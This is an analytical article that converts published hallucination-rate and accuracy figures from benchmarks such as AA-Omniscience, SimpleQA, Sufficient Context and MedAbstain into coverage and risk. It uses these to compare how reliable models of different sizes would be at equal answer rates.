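Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience leaderboard in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from tax and case law to programming libraries. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt tells them to say when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

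A second language model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct. Three measures follow from these marks:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.
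- The Omniscience Index, now called the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100.

Jackson and colleagues compared open-weight models, whose parameter counts are known because anyone can download them. Accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not reliably fall. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which had a better index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

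The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46% of questions, or about 40% of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but this cannot be correct, because accuracy and the hallucination rate would then be shares of the same total and add up to 142%.

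### Converting the scores to coverage and risk

With accuracy A and hallucination rate H, the conversion is:

wrong answers = H(1 − A)

coverage = A + H(1 − A)

risk = H(1 − A) / (A + H(1 − A))

The first line is exact. The other two ignore partial answers, which makes coverage slightly too low. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the conversion gives a coverage of 38%, but the model attempted 42% of the questions, so about 4% of its replies were partially correct. The 42% figure is the lowest share that any model attempted at launch. It must be Haiku's, because every other model had a hallucination rate of at least 48% and so attempted at least 48% of the questions.

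| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Risk | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 38% | 58% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 67% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 78% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 88% | 56% | −10 |

Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, but the answers it gives are wrong about as often, with a difference in risk of 2 points and a standard error of a little over 1 point. Almost all of the difference in hallucination rate comes from coverage. If GPT-5 withheld answers at random until it answered 38% of the questions, as Haiku does, it would get 17% right and 21% wrong. Its hallucination rate would fall from 81% to 25%, about the same as Haiku's.

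GPT-5's index would also rise, from −10 to −4, which is better than Haiku's −6. The index equals coverage × (1 − 2 × risk), so it is negative for any model that gets more than half of its answers wrong. Such a model can raise its index by declining questions at random. At launch, all but three of the 36 models had a negative index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined everything would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for each error instead of a full point. Random abstention would then raise the index only for models with a risk above 67%.

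### What one operating point implies about lower coverage

Suppose a model has published accuracy A and risk r₀, and an evaluator wants to know its risk at some lower coverage c. In the best case, the system withholds only wrong answers for as long as there are any. It then keeps all its correct answers, and the remaining answers up to c are errors:

lowest possible risk = 1 − A/c, or zero if A is at least c

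Withholding answers at random leaves the risk at r₀, so the true risk lies between the two values if the confidence signal is no worse than chance. Signals usually meet this condition, but token probability was worse than chance for the two Qwen models on PopQA.

At Haiku's coverage of 38%, GPT-5's risk would be between 0% and 56%, compared with 58% for Haiku. Any selection better than chance would therefore give GPT-5 a lower risk than Haiku, though selection would have to lower GPT-5's risk by a few points to rule out sampling error. The difference is clearer for Claude 4.1 Opus, whose risk at 38% coverage would be at most 46%, which is 12 points below Haiku's.

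At equal coverage, two models have the same risk when they give the same number of correct answers. Suppose one model has accuracy A₁ and coverage c₁, and a second has accuracy A₂ and a higher coverage c₂. If the second model withholds answers until its coverage falls to c₁, it matches the first model's risk by keeping a share A₁/A₂ of its correct answers. Withholding answers at random would keep a share c₁/c₂ on average. GPT-5 has to keep 41% of its correct answers to match Haiku, and random withholding would keep 43%.

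We can infer much less about higher coverage from one point, because the model gave no answers to grade on the questions it declined. If Haiku had to answer 88% of the questions, its risk could be anywhere from 25% to 82%. If the questions it declined are at least as hard for it as the ones it answered, the lower limit rises to 58%, and GPT-5 is ahead at that coverage too.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the sizes of these models, so the comparison is between a cheap model and one that Jackson and colleagues say costs substantially more to run.

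### The leaderboard in December 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The new version drops the public questions and those that had become too easy, adds new ones and corrects unclear ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On average, models score 2 points lower on the new version.

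The best net score has risen from 4.8 to 67 in about a year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so the model answers 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its coverage is therefore 91%, its risk 13% and its hallucination rate about 57%.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. It has only 1.7 billion parameters and comes from Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops. *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports the company's own run on the public questions, in which the model's accuracy and hallucination rate were both 7.07%. The model therefore answered about 14% of the questions and got 48% of those answers wrong.

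If Fable 5.2 withheld answers at random until it reached 14% coverage, its risk would still be 13%. Its hallucination rate would be about 2%, lower than that of any model on the leaderboard. The two models' results come from different sets of questions, but this can hardly explain a 35-point difference in risk, because net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

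The comparison is less clear among small models. The table converts other results from the same Liquid AI article. The last column gives the lowest risk each model could have at LFM3-1.7B's coverage with a perfect confidence signal.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Coverage | Risk | Lowest possible risk at 14% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7B | 7.1% | 14% | 48% | 48% |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.5B | 9.1% | 23% | 61% | 33% |
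| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6B | 8.8% | 51% | 83% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7B | 15.7% | 88% | 82% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 9.8% | 35% | 72% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7B | 13.2% | 54% | 76% | 3% |

LFM3-1.7B's risk of 48% lies between the last two columns for every other model, so any of them might do better or worse at equal coverage. To match that risk, Qwen3.5-9B would have to keep 54% of its correct answers and only 16% of its wrong ones. A confidence signal with an AUROC of about 0.75 can achieve this. Semantic entropy exceeded that AUROC for a 3B model on TriviaQA, so Qwen3.5-9B could plausibly match LFM3-1.7B, but it would need a working confidence signal, which LFM3-1.7B does not.

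It is also unclear whether Gemini 4 Argon or Fable 5.2 has the lower risk at equal coverage. Argon's hallucination rate is very low, but its risk depends on its accuracy too. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest net score on version 1.1 in October, at 48. Argon was also tested, so its net score was at most 48, which means its accuracy was at most about 50%. At that accuracy, it would have 52% coverage and a risk of about 4%. Fable 5.2's risk at 52% coverage is between 0% and 13%, so either model could have the lower risk. If Argon's accuracy were below about 21%, Fable 5.2 would have the lower risk even if Fable 5.2 withheld answers at random.

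### When a low hallucination rate misleads

A model's risk depends on its accuracy as well as its hallucination rate. A hallucination rate of 28% means a risk of 53% if the model's accuracy is 20%, and a risk of 22% if its accuracy is 50%. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) treats the hallucination rate as a measure of reliability and uses it to argue against very large models. It cites rates of 28% for the open model GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65% on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, which gives a risk of about 21%. GLM-5.2's answers would be more reliable than Fable 5's only if its accuracy were above 52%.

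In that version, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, ranked first with a hallucination rate of 1%. A model that declined every question would have had a rate of 0%.

The hallucination rate can also fall without any change in how often a model answers. On the earlier version, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a score of 43, so it answered 24% of the questions incorrectly and had a coverage of 91%. Fable 5.2 has the same coverage on version 1.1, but its risk is 13%, down from 26%, and its hallucination rate is 57%, down from 73%. The questions are not the same, but version 1.1 is harder for most models, so the improvement is probably real. Because coverage is equal, the improvement can only come from more correct answers.

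Combining accuracy and the hallucination rate in one score can also penalize a model for answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis combines them in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for up to 10 points and one minus the hallucination rate for up to 5. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right, gets 12 wrong and doesn't fully answer 9. This earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, a total of 10.04. If the model replaced one abstention with a correct answer, it would earn 8.0 and 2.0, or 10.00 in total. The score would fall because the 12 errors would make up a larger share of the questions that the model did not get right.

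### Two models of the same size

Liquid AI has also published results for two models with the same number of parameters, about 8 billion, but very different coverage. They are LFM2-8B-A1B (October 2025) and its successor, LFM2.5-8B-A1B (May 2026). Both use only a fraction of those parameters for any one token. The table converts the figures in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, which also covers models from other companies.

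| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Risk | Lowest possible risk at 42% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 8B | 7.3% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 83% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8B | 8.7% | 37% | 42% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 17.2% | 83% | 86% | 80% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 8.1% | 64% | 67% | 88% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | 14.6% | 76% | 79% | 82% | 65% |
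| Gemma 4 26B | 26B | 14.4% | 89% | 91% | 84% | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.5B | 18.8% | 86% | 89% | 79% | 55% |

The new model answers 33% of all questions incorrectly, down from 86%. But its risk fell only from 92% to 79%, because it answers 42% of the questions and gets only 8.7% of all questions right. For half of its answers to be right, it would have to reduce its coverage to about 17% without losing any correct answers. The model card, reproduced in Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, advises against using the model for knowledge-intensive questions unless it can look things up.

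Better abstention may not explain the whole improvement. Even with a perfect abstention signal, the old model could not have gone below 83% at this coverage, because it gave fewer correct answers. If the difference in accuracy is real, at least 3 of the 13 points must therefore come from better answers. But that difference would amount to only 8 more correct answers on a test of 600 questions, the size of the original public set, and could be due to chance.

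Liquid AI added a stage of reinforcement learning to teach the model to abstain from questions it cannot answer reliably. The reward uses the model's average score over several attempts at the same question. But the company also increased the training data from 12 trillion to 38 trillion tokens, doubled the vocabulary, lengthened the context window and made the model reason before every answer. Comparing the two models therefore shows that coverage can change greatly at a fixed size, but not how much the abstention training contributed.

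LFM2.5-8B-A1B compares less favourably with other companies' models than the hallucination rates suggest. Qwen3.5-4B has half as many parameters in total and a hallucination rate of 83%, but its risk is only half a point higher. With a slightly useful confidence signal, it would be more reliable than LFM2.5-8B-A1B at 42% coverage. Qwen3-30B would be as reliable as LFM2.5-8B-A1B even if it withheld answers at random. To match that reliability, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B would need a signal that keeps about 60% of their correct answers, compared with 53% and 46% by chance. Gemma 4 E4B could not match it even with a perfect signal, although its accuracy is lower by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

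### SimpleQA and the caution of earlier models

The same bounds apply to two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini has a risk of 54% at 48% coverage, and o4-mini has a risk of 76% at 99% coverage. If o4-mini answered only 48% of the questions, its risk would be between 50% and 76%, so the published figures don't show which model is more reliable at equal coverage.

They do show that o4-mini would need an excellent signal to match the other model. It would have to keep 22 of its 24 correct answers per 100 questions while discarding 49 of its 75 wrong ones. If its signal keeps a share u of the correct answers and uᵏ of the wrong ones (a generalisation of the u³ signal used earlier), the signal's AUROC is k/(k + 1) and would have to be about 0.92. Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-5's stated confidence on the same test. With that AUROC, o4-mini's risk would be about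 59%, and the gap between the models would shrink from 22 points to between 4 and 5. Most of the difference in native risk would then come from coverage, and a smaller part from better answers or better selection.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) that early models often avoided questions, while models that were larger and had more training to follow instructions gave plausible but wrong answers much more often. Because size and training changed together, the finding does not show that size alone makes models less cautious. Within the Llama 3.1 family, AbstentionBench found that size had almost no effect on abstention.

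### What a native operating point leaves open

A model's accuracy at its native operating point depends on how often it answers as well as on its knowledge. In Liquid AI's October figures, Qwen3.5-9B answered 13.2% of the questions correctly and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B 15.7%. The larger model does not necessarily have less knowledge, because it attempted only 54% of the questions while the smaller one attempted 88%. At 54% coverage, the 4B model's risk would be between 71% and 82%, a range that includes the 9B model's 76%. The published figures therefore don't establish which model is more reliable at equal coverage. The same problem applies to the leaderboard's charts of accuracy against size, because they combine models' knowledge with how often they answer.

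An abstention on the leaderboard may not be a sign of caution, because the grading instructions count empty replies and refusals as not attempted. Empty replies and refusals both give a model a lower hallucination rate than wrong answers would.

Artificial Analysis removes questions that most models get right, and these are probably the ones that a model with a good confidence signal would still answer at low coverage. A model that abstains well could therefore have a much lower risk in ordinary use, where many questions are easy, than on the leaderboard. Removing easy questions could also change the gap between small and large models, depending on which lose more correct answers.

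A native operating point can also move when the model stays the same. Moon's experiments showed that prompt wording strongly affects abstention, and Liquid AI's two articles contain a similar case. Gemma 4 E4B had a coverage of 67% and a risk of 88% in May, but 35% and 72% in October. That 16-point fall in risk is larger than the 13-point difference between LFM2-8B-A1B and its retrained successor. A different setting for Gemma, such as whether it reasoned before answering, is more likely to be the main cause than different questions, because Qwen3.5-4B's coverage and risk changed by less than 3 points between the two tests.

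## Does size matter less when the evidence is supplied?

When the evidence is supplied, a large model loses much of its advantage in memory but still reads better than a small one. In one study of fact-checking with short passages, a model with 9 billion parameters would do about as well at equal coverage as two models more than three times its size. On questions that combine facts from longer documents, a wide gap remained between small and large models. None of the studies discussed here matched the coverage of different models, but several published enough counts to calculate limits on the models' risk at a common coverage.

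### Recalling a fact and reading a document

Supplying documents can let a model correctly answer questions it can't answer from memory, which abstention can't do. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested Mistral 7B on Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts. The model got 6.6% of them right from memory and 28.8% with documents. At 50% coverage, even with a perfect confidence signal, 87% of its answers would be wrong without the documents, compared with 42% with them.

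Access to sources can matter more than a large difference in size. On *HalluHard* (2026), a test with multi-turn conversations, the average hallucination rate without web search was 85% for GPT-5 nano and 72% for GPT-5. Web search lowered the rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%. The published results include no small model with search, so they don't show whether one would match a larger model.

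Small models may still be worse at reading the evidence they are given. Joren and colleagues separated questions whose documents contained enough information from those whose documents did not. When the information was sufficient, Gemma 2 27B got 64% right on HotpotQA, which supplied five short passages per question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 68%. On Musique, which supplied 20 passages per question, Gemma got 23% right and Gemini 83%. These are shares of all questions at each model's native coverage, but abstention alone can't close a gap as wide as the one on Musique. At 80% coverage, Gemma would be wrong on at least 71% of its answers there.

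### The same passages for models of different sizes

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026) comes closest to isolating how well models judge evidence. It used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The models received at least eight short passages with each claim and could not search for more. Some passages were notes that annotators had written about that claim, and the rest concerned other claims.

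The study tested four models as single judges: Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B. It also tested a majority vote over five readings by the 9B model, and a procedure called a Tribunal. In a Tribunal, two models quote passages for or against the claim. An auditor model then judges what each quotation shows, without being told which side it was meant to support, and ordinary code derives a verdict or abstains.

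A judge could call a claim supported, refuted or subject to conflicting evidence, or reply that there was not enough information. "Not enough information" was the correct reply for 45 claims. The table treats that reply as an abstention, so coverage is the share of claims that got one of the other three verdicts. The earlier analysis of Abdaljalil and colleagues' study did not treat it as an abstention.

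| System | Definite verdicts | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 203 | 68% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B judge | 146 | 49% | 19% |
| Gemma 31B judge | 159 | 53% | 24% |
| Nemotron 30B judge | 79 | 26% | 28% |
| Vote of five, 9B | 212 | 71% | 23% |
| Tribunal, 9B | 166 | 55% | 22% |
| Tribunal, 27B | 153 | 51% | 21% |

The 9B judge was right on 186 claims and the 27B judge on 156, counting correct replies of "not enough information". The larger model scored lower because it reached a verdict far less often, not because it was worse at reading the evidence. Its verdicts were wrong slightly less often.

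To compare the two judges at 146 verdicts, the 9B judge would have to withhold 57. Withholding them at random would leave it with about 110 correct verdicts, against 118 for the 27B judge. To match the 27B judge, it would need to keep 77% of its correct verdicts and only 56% of its wrong ones, which requires a signal with an AUROC of about 0.69. The stated confidence of small models fell short of that in Shen's tests, but other signals could achieve it. If both judges gave 203 verdicts, the 27B judge would match the 9B judge if 35 of its 57 additional verdicts were correct.

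The other two large models had no clear advantage over the 9B judge. If the 9B judge withheld verdicts at random to match Gemma's coverage, it would have about 120 correct verdicts, and Gemma had 121. At Nemotron's coverage, it would have about 60, and Nemotron had 57. With so few claims, each risk has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so differences this small could be chance. The judges' prompt asked for a confidence with every verdict, so the saved replies should be enough to draw the full risk-coverage curves.

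The two Tribunals can be compared almost directly, without adjustment, because their coverage differs by only 4 points. Their risk differs by 1 point. Using a Tribunal instead of a single judge did not help much either. At 55% coverage, the 9B Tribunal's risk was only 3 points below what the 9B judge would have had by withholding verdicts at random. A Tribunal's outcome depended mostly on which model was the auditor, and the 27B auditor was as strict about accepting supporting evidence as the 27B judge.

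One example of this reluctance involved a claim that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the act and the jail term but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, but the 27B judge replied that there was not enough information. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model followed it more literally. The researchers had developed that prompt with the 9B model, and they ran every model in compressed form with reasoning switched off, which may have favoured the smaller model.

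### When the answer is not in the document

A model can have two reasons to decline a question about a document. The document may not contain the answer, in which case every model should decline, or the answer may be there but hard to work out, in which case a better model should answer more often. A single coverage figure combines both kinds of refusal, so two models could each answer 60% of a test even if one declined the unanswerable questions and the other declined the hard ones.

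The fact-checking study tested the first case by removing the annotators' notes and leaving only passages about other claims. The 9B judge still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the 27B judge on 21. The lower count alone doesn't show that the larger model had better judgment, because it also gave fewer verdicts when the evidence was present. The 9B judge decided 2.1 claims for each one it left undecided with the evidence and 0.17 without it, a ratio of 12.5. The 27B judge decided 0.95 and 0.075, a ratio of 12.6. By this measure, both models responded equally well to the missing evidence and differed only in how readily they gave a verdict.

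Between 63% and 81% of those verdicts still matched the fact-checkers', because a passage about another claim was sometimes relevant or because the model had learned the facts in training.

Joren and colleagues reported the opposite pattern. In their summary, large models do well when the context is sufficient (contains enough information for a definite answer) but often answer wrongly instead of abstaining when it isn't, while smaller models often err or abstain even with sufficient context. The table gives their results for a set of difficult questions that people had labelled. The percentages correspond to 63 questions with sufficient context and 52 without. The last two columns combine both groups, and the last one gives the range of possible risk if every model answered 74 of the 115 questions, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did.

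| Model | Sufficient: declined / wrong | Insufficient: declined / wrong | Coverage | Risk at 64% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% / 13% | 62% / 15% | 70% | 14–20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% / 3% | 54% / 37% | 70% | 20–26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% / 14% | 50% / 40% | 77% | 22–34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% / 17% | 73% / 19% | 64% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3% / 25% | 56% / 35% | 73% | 32–40% |

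The upper end of each range assumes that answers are withheld at random, and the lower end assumes a perfect signal for which to withhold. Gemma would be wrong on at least 32% of its answers and GPT-4o on at most 20%, so a gap remains at equal coverage, though it could be as small as nine errors in 74 answers. Gemma's main weakness was reading the context, since it erred about as often as Claude and less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro when the context was insufficient. These results therefore don't support the idea that larger models are more prone to guess when evidence is missing.

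Newer tests separate missing evidence from difficulty more carefully. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) starts with questions that all the leading models tested could answer from a passage. It then alters the question or the passage, for example by deleting a fact or adding a contradiction, so that a failure reflects the alteration and not the original difficulty. A refusal counts as correct only if the model also identifies the right kind of defect.

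Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found that neither size nor longer reasoning improved performance. Their size comparison covered three open model families, including Qwen 1.5 from 0.5B to 72B, but not at matched coverage. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with one document, refusing correctly in 73% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with several, at 47%. GPT-4o missed only 4% of the necessary refusals with one document, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

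In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), models answered questions about what they saw in a building. Larger models in two Qwen families recognised more of the questions they should decline, but the pattern did not hold across families. AbstentionBench found almost no effect of size within the Llama 3.1 family. A model could also decline more unanswerable questions because it declines more questions of every kind, so interpreting these results requires the abstention rate on answerable questions.

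Some tests control what evidence the model has. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote 54 questions about invented companies and people, which no model could know from training, and asked each one with and without the relevant documents. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) adds the evidence for a question in four steps. The first two are insufficient, the third is just enough, and the fourth adds more support or harmless text. A model should switch from abstaining to answering at the third step. If it answers earlier, it is ignoring a gap in the evidence. If it still abstains at the third step, the reason may be that the question is hard for it.

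### Using sufficiency to select answers

Joren and colleagues argue against having a system decline every question for which a checking program finds the context insufficient, because the models in their study still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model supplied the missing fact itself, and sometimes it guessed between two options.

Their alternative uses the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, along with a yes-or-no label from FLAMe, a separate 24B model, for whether the supplied evidence is sufficient. A logistic regression combines the two into one score, and the system withholds answers that score below a threshold.

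Joren and colleagues compared this score with the same model's own estimate alone at every coverage level. They did not match coverage between models. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by more than 10% for Gemma at low coverage and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro near 70% coverage. On Musique, where Gemma's overall accuracy was only 18%, the sufficiency label did not improve Gemma's accuracy.

Running a 24B checker would cancel much of the saving from using a 7B model, so Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral 7B to abstain. They replaced the answers to a fifth of the training questions with "I don't know". After training, the model declined only 1% to 2% of the Musique questions, down from 12%, and it answered about 75% of all questions wrongly, up from 59%.

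### Medical questions with a detail removed

Some tasks supply only part of the information needed to answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice medical questions that describe a patient, but the medical knowledge has to come from the model's memory. Its test, MedAbstain, presents each question complete or without its most informative detail, and with or without an option to abstain.

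The table shows results for Qwen2.5 on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The fourth column is the odds of abstaining without the detail divided by the odds with it, so 1 means that removing the detail did not change the odds.

| Size | Declined, complete question | Declined, detail removed | Ratio of odds | Risk, detail removed |
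|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9% | 9% | 1.0 | 75% |
| 1.5B | 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 65% |
| 3B | 19% | 27% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 7B | 38% | 49% | 1.6 | 51% |
| 14B | 13% | 21% | 1.8 | 49% |

The abstention rate did not rise steadily with size, and Machcha and colleagues conclude that larger models bring little improvement. But the response to the missing detail grew with size, from none at 0.5B to a ratio of 1.8 at 14B. On AMBOSS, a private question bank, the ratio rose less regularly, from 1.1 to 1.6. The 7B model's high abstention rate mostly reflects a general tendency to decline questions, since it also declined 38% of the complete ones.

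Coverage was not matched here either. If the 14B model withheld answers at random until its coverage fell to the 7B model's 51%, its risk would stay at 49%, slightly below the 7B model's risk of 51%. Llama 3.1 8B declined only 4% of the questions with a missing detail and was wrong on 45% of its answers, so it too would probably have a lower risk at equal coverage than the Qwen model, which declined far more often.

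The four GPT models had no recorded abstentions in about 45,000 answers across all the conditions that allowed them. Overconfidence may not be the only reason, because the program may have recorded some abstentions as other answers. Adding the option to abstain lowered GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on MedQA from 54% to 41%, which is odd if the model never used it. GPT-4.1 answered all of the questions with a missing detail and got 35% of them wrong. Even if it withheld answers at random, it would be 16 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B at 51% coverage, because it has more medical knowledge.

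An answer counts as correct here if it matches the answer to the original question, which a model might reach by a lucky guess. Human annotators reviewed 49 questions with a missing detail and thought a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models they checked abstained on only 5 of those 38.

### The other meaning of "coverage"

MedAbstain also measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The method uses graded held-out questions to set a cutoff so that the set contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, here 90%.

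In conformal prediction, "coverage" is the probability that a model's prediction set contains the correct answer. In MedAbstain, 90% coverage means that the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, not that the model answers 90% of the questions. Two models with the same conformal coverage can have very different abstention rates.

Conformal prediction added a measure of uncertainty for models that always answer. On MedQA, GPT-4.1's average prediction set grew from 1.9 options to 2.7 when a detail was missing, although its recorded abstention rate stayed at zero. Less accurate models also tended to have larger sets. An operator could use set size as a confidence signal and answer only when the set is small, but Machcha and colleagues did not measure the risk of this rule at a given share of questions answered.

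The sets are not always informative. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the sets for GPT-4o contained all five options, which guarantees that they include the correct answer but does not show how unsure the model was. The study's main finding, that offering an option to abstain raises uncertainty more than removing a detail does, has a similar weakness because the option to abstain is a sixth candidate for the set. The set can therefore grow even if the model is no less sure of the answer.
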